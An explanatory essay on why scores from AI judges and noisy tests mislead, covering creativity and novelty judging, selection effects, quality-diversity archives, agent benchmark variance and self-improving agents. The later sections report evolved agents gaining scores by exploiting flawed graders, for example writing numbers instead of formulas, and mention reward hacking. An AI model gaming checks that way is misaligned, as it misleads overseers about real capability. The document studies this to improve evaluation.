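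The program kept to English grammar and used words that sound deep, so these sentences are not pure noise. Weak output from a language model usually has both features, so it is more likely to pass for original thought than the engineer's 400 random characters, which have neither.

People can sometimes tell text written for a purpose from text that only looks like it. Lamb and colleagues describe a test of JAPE, a program that writes riddles. Children rated human jokes as funnier and more joke-like than human-written non-jokes, with JAPE's riddles in between. College students gave broadly the same ratings, though they agreed little with one another on how funny each text was. A riddle may be easier to judge than a profound saying because readers notice at once if the punchline doesn't work.

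### Three kinds of judge on the same stories

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected very short stories from 60 people and from 60 language models available in 2024. Each story had to use three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The experts were two graduate psychology students with experience of creative writing. The researchers also recruited 96 members of the public, and used Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 as AI judges. These are the average creativity ratings out of 5:

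| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The AI stories were longer and used more complicated sentences, but they resembled one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurs 33 times in them, whereas no five-word sequence occurs more than twice in the human stories. The experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more in meaning from others written for the same prompt words. The non-experts and the AI judges rated stories higher when they used more distinct words, and lower when they differed more from the rest. They seem to have mistaken elaborate wording, rather than randomness, for creativity, even when the ideas were common.

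This explanation is plausible but unproven. The analysis pooled the human and AI stories without controlling for who wrote each one. Since the AI stories were wordier and more alike, any judge who liked AI writing for some other reason would have shown the same pattern.

The judges also guessed whether a person or a model had written each story. The experts were right 94 percent of the time, the non-experts 81 percent and the AI judges 71 percent. Because the experts could usually tell who had written a story without being told, their preference for the human stories could reflect a dislike of AI writing as well as a judgment of creativity.

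### Random error and shared bias

A simple model of a rating has three parts:

score = quality + shared bias + individual error

Averaging scores from several judges reduces their individual errors but not a bias they all share. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the random error in the average of n judges' scores has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ equal to one point, nine judges reduce it to a third of a point. But if all nine overrate wordy stories by half a point, the average keeps that half-point bias.

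The three AI judges in the story study agreed closely. Their reliability, a measure that is 1 when judges agree perfectly, was between 0.86 and 0.94 for creativity and related qualities, compared with 0.43 to 0.71 for the non-experts. But the AI judges' preference for AI stories was the furthest from the experts' view, so their close agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Adding a fourth AI judge of the same kind would have made the average look more reliable without correcting that preference. Calling one model many times does even less, because it averages out only that model's sampling randomness.

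More judges help when their errors are mostly independent. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate students' solutions to practical problems, then compared the ratings with reference scores from at least three engineers per solution. A single rating correlated with the reference at only 0.44, or 0.47 when the rater had first seen scored examples. If we treat the reference as the truth and the raters' errors as independent, averaging five ratings would raise the correlation from 0.44 to about 0.74.

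Several scores from one judge can provide less independent evidence than scores from several judges. Laverghetta and colleagues also had raters score each solution for cleverness, rarity and distance from everyday ideas. Among people, these scores correlated with one another and with originality at 0.45 to 0.67. For two small AI models that had seen the examples, some correlations with originality reached 0.99, so those scores added little information to the originality score.

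### Five generated questions against one

AI judges now score research ideas as well as stories. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduces RQ-Bench, a set of 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Language models identified the gaps in earlier research that each paper addressed and the questions it answered. Each question therefore takes its direction from the paper and its wording from a model. Six models then each wrote five questions of their own based on the same earlier research.

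Two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap and for non-obviousness. A trivial next step scores 0 for non-obviousness, and a striking angle that the earlier papers do not hint at scores 3. Two human experts, who did not know the source of the questions, judged non-obviousness in 50 randomly chosen cases. These are the results for questions by GPT-5.5:

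| Judge | GPT-5.5 wins | Tie | Paper's question wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 30% | 18% |

Sinhahajari and colleagues call the high AI scores a "novelty mirage". But in the AI judges' figures, GPT-5.5 wins whenever the best of its five questions outscores the paper's single question. If all six questions were equally good and no scores tied, GPT-5.5 would win five times in six, or 83 percent of the time. Ties can only lower that figure. Gemini's 82 percent is therefore close to what a judge would produce if it saw no difference between the two kinds of question.

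The full benchmark gave similar results. When the judges saw all six questions together, GPT-5.5 won on non-obviousness 79 percent of the time with Gemini as judge and 53 percent with DeepSeek. The only result above 83 percent was for addressing a gap, where GPT-5.5 won 89 percent of the time with Gemini as judge. That does suggest a real preference, probably because the instructions told the models to list gaps in the earlier papers and write questions that would close them.

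The same arithmetic reverses the conclusion for a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. With Gemini as the judge, the best of five Qwen questions won 39.5 percent of the comparisons with the paper's question on non-obviousness and lost 39.6 percent. If all six questions had been equally good, the paper's would have ranked alone at the top at most one time in six. Gemini evidently rated a typical Qwen question below the paper's.

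The average scores have the same flaw. When Gemini scored each question separately for non-obviousness, the best of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.98, while the papers' questions averaged 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.87. The highest of five independent draws from scores like the papers' would average about 2.4. Five questions about the same background are probably not independent, which would lower that number. Still, an average of 1.98 for the best question is no evidence that Gemini rated a typical GPT-5.5 question above a typical paper's question.

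Sinhahajari and colleagues also report that showing the questions side by side strengthened the AI judges' preference. GPT-5.5's win rate with Gemini rose from 44.5 to 79.3 percent, while ties fell from 48.4 to 12.4 percent. A judge who broke ties at random would also have moved most of them to the side with five questions.

The experts' comparison did not have this flaw. The published examples show each expert choosing between the paper's question and one question by GPT-5.5, the one that came out best of its five. If the two were equally good, each should have won about half of the decided cases. Expert 1 preferred the paper's question by 39 to 7, a split that chance would almost never produce. Expert 2 preferred it by 28 to 19, and fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

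The AI judges missed a weakness that at least one expert saw clearly, but the evidence that they preferred the generated questions is much weaker. The researchers could test this preference by having the AI judges compare the same pairs of questions that the experts saw.

The experts and the AI judges are likely to differ for two other reasons. The researchers told the AI judges to compare each question only with the supplied papers and to ignore anything else they knew. Experts cannot easily ignore what they know about their field, so they may mark down a question that the supplied papers do not answer but other papers do. The papers' questions also had an advantage, because the researchers chose papers from the most cited tenth of each subfield.

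Agreement on individual cases was low among both the experts and the AI judges. The two experts chose the same outcome in 60 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance given their overall preferences. The AI judges agreed with each other in 52 percent of cases, compared with an expected 47 percent. With only 50 cases, both differences could be due to chance.

### Narrow questions

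The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and tied to one background paper. In one case, that paper was about AlphaZero. GPT-5.5 asked what AlphaZero would need to learn shogi under a particular rule about the king entering enemy territory. The published paper had asked how to use tree search, AlphaZero's method of looking ahead, in training language models to reason. Both experts chose the published question, and both AI judges chose GPT-5.5's.

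A distance measure would not have detected this. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared embeddings and found that the generated questions were further in meaning from the background than the papers' questions were, so by that measure the narrow, generated questions were more novel.

The researchers then asked the same AI judges to score how much each research question depended on the background paper's own method, data or results, from 0 to 3, with lower scores for broader questions. This time, they compared the paper's question with the broadest of GPT-5.5's five. Even with that advantage, GPT-5.5's question was broader in only 4.5 percent of the side-by-side comparisons judged by Gemini and narrower in 75.7 percent. With DeepSeek as the judge, it was broader in 7.5 percent and narrower in 60.4 percent. If the questions had been equally broad, the paper's would have come out broadest at most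 one time in six, so this result is much firmer than the one for novelty.

Sinhahajari and colleagues also say that the narrowness scores track the experts' views of non-obviousness. On the 50 cases, the AI judges' choice of the broader question matched Expert 1's choice of the less obvious one 72 to 76 percent of the time, and Expert 2's 46 to 50 percent. But always picking the paper's question, without reading either one, would have matched the experts' choices 78 and 56 percent of the time, respectively. The narrowness score shows that the generated questions are narrower as a group, but it has not yet been shown to identify which individual questions an expert would reject.

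The researchers then had Gemini write a broader set of questions by dropping the instructions that they be specific, answerable and based on a listed gap. The average narrowness score fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same average Gemini gave the papers' questions, but the experts still preferred the papers' questions in 62 and 56 percent of cases. Gemini, as judge, gave the new questions an average originality score of 1.90, down from 2.39 for the earlier set. It may have been scoring specific detail as novelty.

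### What a change of prompt can do

RQ-Bench used one set of instructions for its novelty judges. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much such judges' verdicts depend on their instructions. They started with papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They kept 154 highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and 145 poorly rated papers with the opposite reviews. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, telling it only the research area.

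Six AI judges from Anthropic and OpenAI then chose the more novel idea in each of 154 pairs. One set paired a praised paper with a criticized one, and the other paired a praised paper with a generated idea. To make the verdicts more consistent, the researchers called each judge six times per pair, three times in each order, and took the majority. They changed one part of the setup at a time.

A small change in the prompt's wording affected accuracy the most. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on pairs that included a generated idea, counting a tie as half.

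| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewers mentioned | Reviewers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 |

With ties counted as failures, the gap between the last two prompts for GPT-5.4 was 52.6 points. Its verdict changed on 55.8 percent of the pairs. Ties were so rare that changes to or from a tie account for at most about 12 points of that figure, so GPT-5.4 reversed its choice outright on more than two pairs in five.

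Sternlicht and colleagues argue that this instability does not depend on their labels, because two opposite verdicts on one pair cannot both be right. That is slightly too strong, since predicting what reviewers said is a different task from judging novelty, so opposite verdicts could both be right. But a practitioner could reasonably use either prompt to measure novelty, and the two would give very different results.

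The perfect score for Opus 4.6 is also less impressive than it looks. Mentioning the reviewers helped only when one of the two ideas was generated. When people had written both, it changed no judge's score by more than 1.3 points. Perhaps mentioning a conference led the judges to look for the idea from a real submission, which is easier than deciding which idea is newer. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan in a shared format to remove differences in style, but the differences in score between the two prompts mostly remained. For GPT-5.4, on pairs with a generated idea, the difference grew to 68 points. But the rewriting could not remove differences in content, such as how precisely an idea describes its method.

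The judges also tend to overrate ideas that string known methods together. The standard prompt warns them not to give credit for this. When the researchers removed that warning and two related ones, every judge scored lower on the pairs with a generated idea, by 4.9 to 13.3 points. Most judges' scores barely changed on human pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas more often rely on such combinations, which can look original because nobody has put those particular parts together before.

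People often use AI judges to decide which of two systems has better ideas, so the researchers tested this by comparing ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus won 38 percent of the pairs under the standard prompt and 67 percent under the prompt that mentioned reviewers, so a developer could have reported either model as the better one by choosing the prompt. The GPT judges' figures moved by at most seven percentage points in any comparison of this kind.

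### Retrieval, more reasoning and a new format

An obvious remedy is to show the judge related work. Sternlicht and colleagues gave each judge five abstracts of earlier papers per idea. This raised some judges' scores by up to 16 points, left others unchanged and lowered scores in a few tests. They also built a stronger judge from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, and gave it unlimited literature searches. It scored 0.78 out of 1 at deciding whether individual ideas were novel. Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost.

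To find out how retrieval can do harm, the researchers examined ten ideas that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly without the abstracts and wrongly with them. They chose only cases where all three calls agreed both times, so these errors were not random. Reviewers had praised one idea for combining two mathematical tools for comparing probability distributions. GPT-5.4 called it new without the abstracts, but with them it matched each tool to a different abstract and classified the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. It made the opposite error on a generated proposal to model taste and smell. Without the abstracts, it correctly classified the proposal as a loose collection of known parts, but with them it noted that none of the five covered the whole proposal and called it novel.

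More calls would not have corrected either mistake. The instructions probably encouraged both by defining novelty relative to the supplied papers. That in effect made the five abstracts the whole reference set, and almost any long list of parts will be missing from five abstracts.

Other remedies did little. Reducing the judges' reasoning effort from high to low lowered their scores by at most seven points, and some judges improved. Rewriting the ideas as plans, with the standard prompt, usually changed scores by a few points, mostly downward. Two tools built specifically to check novelty, both of which run their own literature searches, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

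### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Sternlicht and colleagues had a blinded expert check the labels for their generated ideas. A computer science professor spent about five hours on 30 pairs, 25 of which Opus 4.6 had judged wrongly. The professor chose the published idea every time. This is good evidence that a careful expert can correct errors that an AI judge makes repeatedly, though it comes from one person and a sample of hard cases.

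Experts may still guess the source when it is hidden, as the story study showed. Researchers can guard against this by asking them to guess, then checking whether their preferences hold for the items they got wrong. Using several experts is also worthwhile, because single ratings matched the reference scores only weakly in the study by Laverghetta and colleagues.

Showing each pair in both orders takes little extra effort and catches an error that repetition alone would miss. With the novelty criteria removed from the prompt, Sonnet 4.5 tied on 57.8 percent of the pairs that included a generated idea, splitting its six calls three to three. Six tosses of a fair coin split evenly only 31 percent of the time, and a judge with any real preference would split less often. Random error cannot explain so many ties, so Sonnet must often have chosen an idea because of where it appeared. If the researchers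 had used only one order, many of those ties would have looked like clear preferences.

Items known to be random show what score a judge gives when there is no meaning to find. Given the ratings that Pennycook and colleagues collected, an average profundity score of 2.6 from similar raters is no evidence of meaning. Lamb and colleagues mixed six snippets of business and sports news into their poems for a related reason. The engineer could similarly test the colleague who gave the sorting program nine out of ten by adding programs with randomly chosen steps. These programs would need to look like competent code, since any judge can reject a string of 400 random characters.

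Some evidence also supports scoring narrowness separately, provided judges are asked about it in a separate question. The AI judges in the story study rated originality, surprise and effectiveness along with creativity, and the four ratings correlated at 0.92 to 0.99. Sinhahajari and colleagues instead told their judges to ignore a question's quality and novelty and consider only how much it depended on the source paper. The same two models that had given GPT-5.5's questions high marks for novelty then rated them as much narrower than the published questions.

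## How choosing the best of many attempts rewards luck

The engineer's colleague gave the sorting program nine out of ten. If the engineer had asked for 100 programs and passed along only the highest-rated one, its rating would probably be too high, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors the lucky ones. This inflation is called the selection effect, and a short calculation gives its size.

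### The size of the effect

Suppose an AI system produces 100 ideas whose true quality, q, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge scores each idea once and makes an independent error, e, with the same distribution, so the score is s = q + e. Because q and e are independent, their variances add, and the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

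To find out how much of that is quality, let τ be the standard deviation of true quality and σ that of the judge's error. An idea with score s has quality q only if the error was s − q, so with an average quality of 0 the probability of each q is proportional to:

exp(−q²/2τ²) × exp(−(s − q)²/2σ²)

Completing the square turns this into a single normal distribution for q. Its mean is the shrinkage formula, written here for any average quality μ:

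expected q = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (s − μ)

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. When τ and σ are both 1, it is one half, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.77 and the other 1.77 points of its score are luck. The formula needs no special correction for the winner because, as long as the errors are independent, the other 99 scores add no information about its quality.

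| Ideas | Noise (σ) | Average top score | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

Generating more ideas and picking the one with the highest score yields a better winner, but also one whose score overstates its quality by more. Noise in a judge's scores raises the winning score while lowering the winner's actual quality, so a team that compared judges by their winners' scores would prefer the least accurate one.

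The benefit of having more ideas depends on the noise being normal. Suppose instead that the judge has a rare fault and gives one idea in a hundred a score of 10, whatever its quality. Among ten ideas, the fault probably doesn't occur, and the winner's expected quality is about 0.98. Among 100 ideas it occurs 63 percent of the time, and the expected quality falls to 0.65. Among 1,000 it is practically certain, and the winner is no better than an idea picked at random. (If a system can trigger the fault deliberately, the problem is reward hacking.)

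Scoring the winner again gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, because the new error is independent of the error that helped it win. In the first example, the second score would average 1.77. Rescoring doesn't improve the choice, which requires more scores before the team picks a winner. If the team can collect 100 scores in total and σ = 1, how it divides them makes little difference. Scoring 100 ideas once each gives a winner with an average quality of 1.77, and scoring 25 ideas four times each gives 1.76. With σ = 3, scoring 100 ideas once each gives 0.79, while scoring ten ideas ten times each gives 1.12.

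### Archives that keep lucky solutions

Quality-diversity algorithms make this kind of choice thousands of times. They search for a collection of solutions that all work well but behave differently. The most widely used, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviors into the cells of a grid. For a walking robot, the cell might depend on how much of the time each foot touches the ground. The algorithm copies a random solution from the grid, alters the copy, and tests it once. The altered copy enters the cell for its behavior if that cell is empty or if the copy scored higher than the current occupant, called the elite.

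MAP-Elites never retests an elite, so a solution that scores well by luck keeps its place until another scores higher. If 1,000 equally good solutions compete for a cell, the recorded score rises to about 3.2 standard deviations of noise above their true quality, which would look like steady progress to anyone watching the scores.

Luck can also put a solution in the wrong cell. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a faulty sensor that registers a robot as walking on three legs when it is using all four. The robot is faster than any real three-legged walker, so it takes the three-legged cell, and the collection then has no three-legged walk.

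A controller can score well on a single test by luck. Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested each controller only once to save computing time. On a simulated one-legged hopper, MAP-Elites scored significantly higher than one of their two new methods, but its solutions were less robust. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, explain that the robot's joints start in random positions in these simulations, and some starts make a controller fall, which ends the test. A hopper controller could therefore get the best score in its cell from one favorable start and fall after a few steps from the next.

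Researchers measure the damage by building a corrected archive. After the search ends, they test every elite many more times, move it to the cell where its typical behavior belongs, and apply the usual rule if two solutions land in the same cell. The search itself never has access to these extra tests. The usual summary of an archive is its QD-score, the sum of the scores in all its cells, and the loss is:

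QD-score loss = (original QD-score − corrected QD-score) / original QD-score

Suppose an archive has three elites with scores of 10, 8 and 6, for a total of 24. On retesting, the first typically scores 5 and the third still scores 6. The second typically scores 7 but belongs in the third's cell, so it replaces the third. The corrected total is 5 + 7 = 12, so half the original total was luck.

Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully retested each solution 50 times. On three of four simulated robots, MAP-Elites lost a larger share of its QD-score than every other method except one. On the fourth, the hopper, it lost about as much as the others. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), Flageat and Cully took the median of 512 tests per solution. On a simulated two-legged walker, MAP-Elites had a lower corrected score than a version that generated every solution at random. They attribute its inflated scores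 to repeated testing of similar solutions until one scores well by luck.

Testing every new solution several times before it enters the archive reduces the role of luck, but it uses up tests on poor solutions. Flageat and Cully found that it could also reduce exploration. A robot that has only just learned to walk will often fall, and a strict entrance test removes it before the search can build on it. They proposed letting new solutions in after one test and retesting them later. Their Archive-sampling method retests the whole archive once per generation and updates each solution's average score. It also keeps several solutions in reserve for each cell, in case the elite turns out to belong in a different cell.

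With that method, a newcomer with a single lucky test can still displace an elite with a long record. A second method, Parallel-Adaptive-sampling, gives each newcomer as many tests as the median solution in the archive has had. Both methods beat all the others on a simulated four-legged ant, the hardest of four tasks. On the other three, Deep-Grid generally did best. This older method keeps many solutions per cell and lets any newcomer replace one of them, even if the newcomer has a lower score. Flageat and Cully gave every method the same number of tests per generation, so giving each newcomer more tests meant trying fewer newcomers.

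Retesting every solution in a large archive is impractical. Extract-ME, a method that Flageat, Huber and colleagues proposed in 2025, reserves a quarter of its tests for retesting old solutions. With 128 tests per generation, that leaves 96 for new ones. When choosing which old solutions to retest, it favors those ranked highest in their cells. It removes them from the archive during retesting, then makes them compete with the new solutions for a place. On standard tasks, it matched or beat the best earlier method for each task.

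### How much agent scores vary

Language-model agents raise the same problem, and luck has a large effect on their scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three language models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They used two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, solved anywhere from 21.4 to 26.4 percent of the problems with the same scaffold and settings.

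These figures are ranges, which tend to grow with the number of runs. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team that ran its agent ten times and published only the best result would raise its score by about 2.3 points without improving the agent.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the most likely token every time, but it did not remove the variation. Rounding and the way computers group requests can still change a token, which changes the rest of the attempt. In two attempts at one problem, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. In one attempt it searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

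On longer tasks, even whether the agent finishes can vary between runs. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked agents to find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. They tried 432 configurations on each of four tasks, with five runs per configuration. In 42 percent of cases, the agent finished in some of the five runs and not in others. Among genuine attempts, differences between configurations explained 46.1 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9 percent.

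The 46.1 percent is the fraction in the shrinkage formula. If a configuration scores 10 points above average in one run, its expected true advantage is about 4.6 points. Averaging five runs divides the run-to-run variance by five and raises the fraction to 81 percent, which fits the researchers' advice to use about five runs.

### Self-improving agents and the number of runs they need

Some agents use such scores to improve themselves. The underlying language model stays fixed, while a proposer (also a language model) rewrites something around it, such as the prompt, a document of skills, a memory or the scaffold. A selector keeps the new version if the agent scores higher with it, and the process repeats. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this process stalls because noisy tests fail to identify the improvements, not because the proposer fails to find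 any. The paper defines a test's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise.

They studied seven published methods with six models on four benchmarks. They completed 1,030 evolution runs, each of which starts from the original agent and ends with a final version, and made more than 2.1 million test attempts. Testing each final version repeatedly let them divide the variance of a reported score into two parts:

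variance of a score = σ² + τ²

Here σ² is evaluation noise, the variance among repeated tests of the same version. The other part, τ², is run-to-run variance, the variance in the final version's true quality when the same method restarts from scratch. Across methods and models, σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points and τ from 0 to 12.3.

To compare two methods, a researcher has to repeat the whole evolution. The number of evolution runs needed per method is:

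N ≥ 2 × [(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / Δ]² × (τ² + σ²)

Δ is the true difference between the methods. The first z is 1.96 for the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the second is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both methods' scores vary.

In nine papers that introduced or inspired such methods, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a single evolution run tested once has a typical standard deviation of about 4.1 points. With these values, the formula gives 2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1², or about 22.8, so each method needs 23 evolution runs. None of the 171 results behind the 3.4-point median had an error estimate, and only six averaged more than one run.

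| Benchmark | Runs for a 1.2-point difference | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points, many tests per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

Testing each final version M times replaces σ² with σ²/M in the formula and leaves τ² unchanged, so it helps most when σ² is the larger part of the variance. The last column shows the effect of many tests per version. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the variance is evaluation noise, they reduce the number of evolution runs needed from 23 to three. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, nine runs are still needed because separate runs end with versions of different quality.

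Zeng and colleagues also simulated the usual practice of one evolution run and one test per method. On Terminal-Bench, this picked the best of four methods 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess. On the other three benchmarks, it did so 51 to 73 percent of the time.

### Real improvements among equal-looking candidates

The hypothesis requires that the proposer actually finds improvements. To check this, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skill documents based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They tested each document 16 times on each of ten different tasks, for 16,000 attempts. A document picked at random gave a success rate of 49.2 percent. Picking the best of the 100 for each task gave an estimated rate of 61.8 percent.

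That comparison suffers from the selection effect, so the researchers built a null model, a tool also used to test whether evolving systems keep producing new behavior. For each task, they simulated 100 equally good documents, repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and analyzed the results exactly as they had the real ones. The best of the 100 equal documents appeared to reach 58.4 percent, so chance would account for about 9.1 of the 12.5 points of apparent improvement. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence of real differences.

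Both curves already include shrinkage. The researchers estimated a document's success rate on a task as (a + successes) / (a + b + attempts), where a and b come from the results of all 100 documents. If a and b were both 50, a document that succeeded in all 16 attempts would get an estimate of 57 percent. The size of the real difference depends on a limit the researchers set on a + b. The excess is 2.2 points with a limit of 30, 3.4 with a limit of 100, and 6.4 with no limit. With the limit of 30, the margins of error overlap.

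The best single document averaged 57.5 percent across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the overall average, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each document's average rests on 160 attempts. If all the documents were equally good and every task had a success rate near one half, luck alone would put the best of 100 about 10 points above the average. That expected lead would be smaller if tasks were easier or harder, but the 8.3-point lead still needs to be compared with its own null model or confirmed in a fresh test before it counts as an improvement.

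### Selectors that miss them

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether selectors could find the better documents in another set of 100, using 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each selector had the result or record of one attempt per document, except the rules from the published methods SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which had two. The researchers used the remaining attempts to estimate quality independently.

| Selector | Picked the better of two |
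|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Score from one attempt | 49.7% |
| SkillOpt-Lite's rule | 48.6% |
| GEPA's rule | 48.6% |
| AI judge scoring each attempt | 45.4% |
| AI judge comparing two attempts | 49.0% |
| AI judge with a checklist of errors | 46.9% |

The AI judges read the full record of an attempt and still did no better than chance. Even after examining all 100 documents, every selector chose a worse one than a perfect selector would choose from fewer than five.

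Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose one document succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. After one attempt each, they tie half the time. If the selector breaks ties at random, it picks the better one only 55 percent of the time. With 16 attempts each, that rises to about 72 percent. The table shows that one or two attempts are too few, but not how well the same selectors would do with more evidence. All the results on individual documents also come from one benchmark and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

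Errors then carry over between rounds, as in MAP-Elites. Zeng and colleagues retested every version that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA had produced in repeated evolution runs on Terminal-Bench. The scores recorded during evolution had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on retesting the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

More testing during evolution recovered some of the missed improvement. In 16 evolution runs of SkillOpt-Lite, the researchers averaged 16 test attempts per candidate instead of using one. The average final score on separate tests rose from 61.4 to 64.4 percent. The best final version's score rose more, from 64.8 to 72.7 percent, but the average is more reliable because it doesn't depend on picking a winner. With single tests, an ordinary version sometimes scored as high as 80 percent by chance. No later candidate could beat that score, so those runs stalled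 within four rounds.

### Large gains from flawed scoring

Published gains of 10 to 40 points are far too large to be noise, but some may come from flawed scoring. Zeng and colleagues found scoring flaws in eight of the 12 benchmarks they examined. The version of SpreadsheetBench used to evolve agents read spreadsheet formulas without calculating them, so it marked every formula as an empty cell. An agent could gain about 30 points by writing plain numbers instead of formulas. On a mathematics benchmark, one answer option was that a stronger result than the others could be proved, and it was correct all 85 times it appeared.

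The researchers picked the rule that seemed most responsible for each gain and added it to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this rule alone recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain. When they then repaired the scoring on the eight flawed benchmarks and rescored the evolved agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

SpreadsheetBench also provides the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the same change raised scores by different amounts under the two graders. With the flawed grader, all eight of SkillOpt-Lite's evolution runs with one small model produced the habit of writing numbers instead of formulas. With the repaired grader, the habit still raised scores by about 6 points, because the repair software could not calculate some formulas. That is only two or three more successes on the 39 tasks used for selection, and two of 12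 newly evolved versions kept the habit.

Some gains were real. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair because the agents had become better at finding the right articles. On ALFWorld, where the researchers found no scoring flaw, two methods that rewrite the scaffold raised the scores of two of the three tested models by 16 to 32 points. The original agent could see only the last two steps of its history, and removing that limit helped on most tasks. A gain that large is easy to detect even in a noisy test, whether it comes from a better agent or a faulty grader.

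Zeng and colleagues did not test systems that evolve a program and score it deterministically. Other researchers have reported steadily accumulating gains with such systems. Checking whether the engineer's program sorts a given list correctly is one of these easier cases, because every test gives the same result, but the program's speed and originality rating still vary from test to test.

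## Testing whether an open-ended agent keeps producing new behavior

Repeated tests can show that one program is better than its rivals, but not whether the system that wrote it will keep producing anything new. Finding out requires tracking all of the system's outputs over time, but a random generator also keeps producing new outputs. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a very simple system, built by a researcher named Hintze, that keeps producing new entities that are all statistically much the same. Researchers in artificial life, who build software worlds where digital organisms evolve, have tried to exclude such cases by counting only novelty that lasts.

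### Activity and the neutral shadow

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed tracking each new component of a system, such as a species, gene or phrase, after it appears. Each component has an activity score that grows at every step by the number of copies that exist, so components that spread widely or last a long time score highly. A random string that is never copied scores close to zero.

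Some useless components last by luck. Suppose a population has 100 programs, and each program in the next generation is a copy of one chosen at random from the current generation. A variant that starts as a single copy has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over, even if it is no better than the rest, so a thousand such variants would produce about ten takeovers.

Bedau and colleagues estimate the effect of luck with a neutral shadow, a copy of the system with selection switched off. It is a null model, like the simulated sets of equally good skill documents. In the shadow, a component's survival doesn't depend on how well it works, so only activity above the shadow's level counts as evidence of adaptation.

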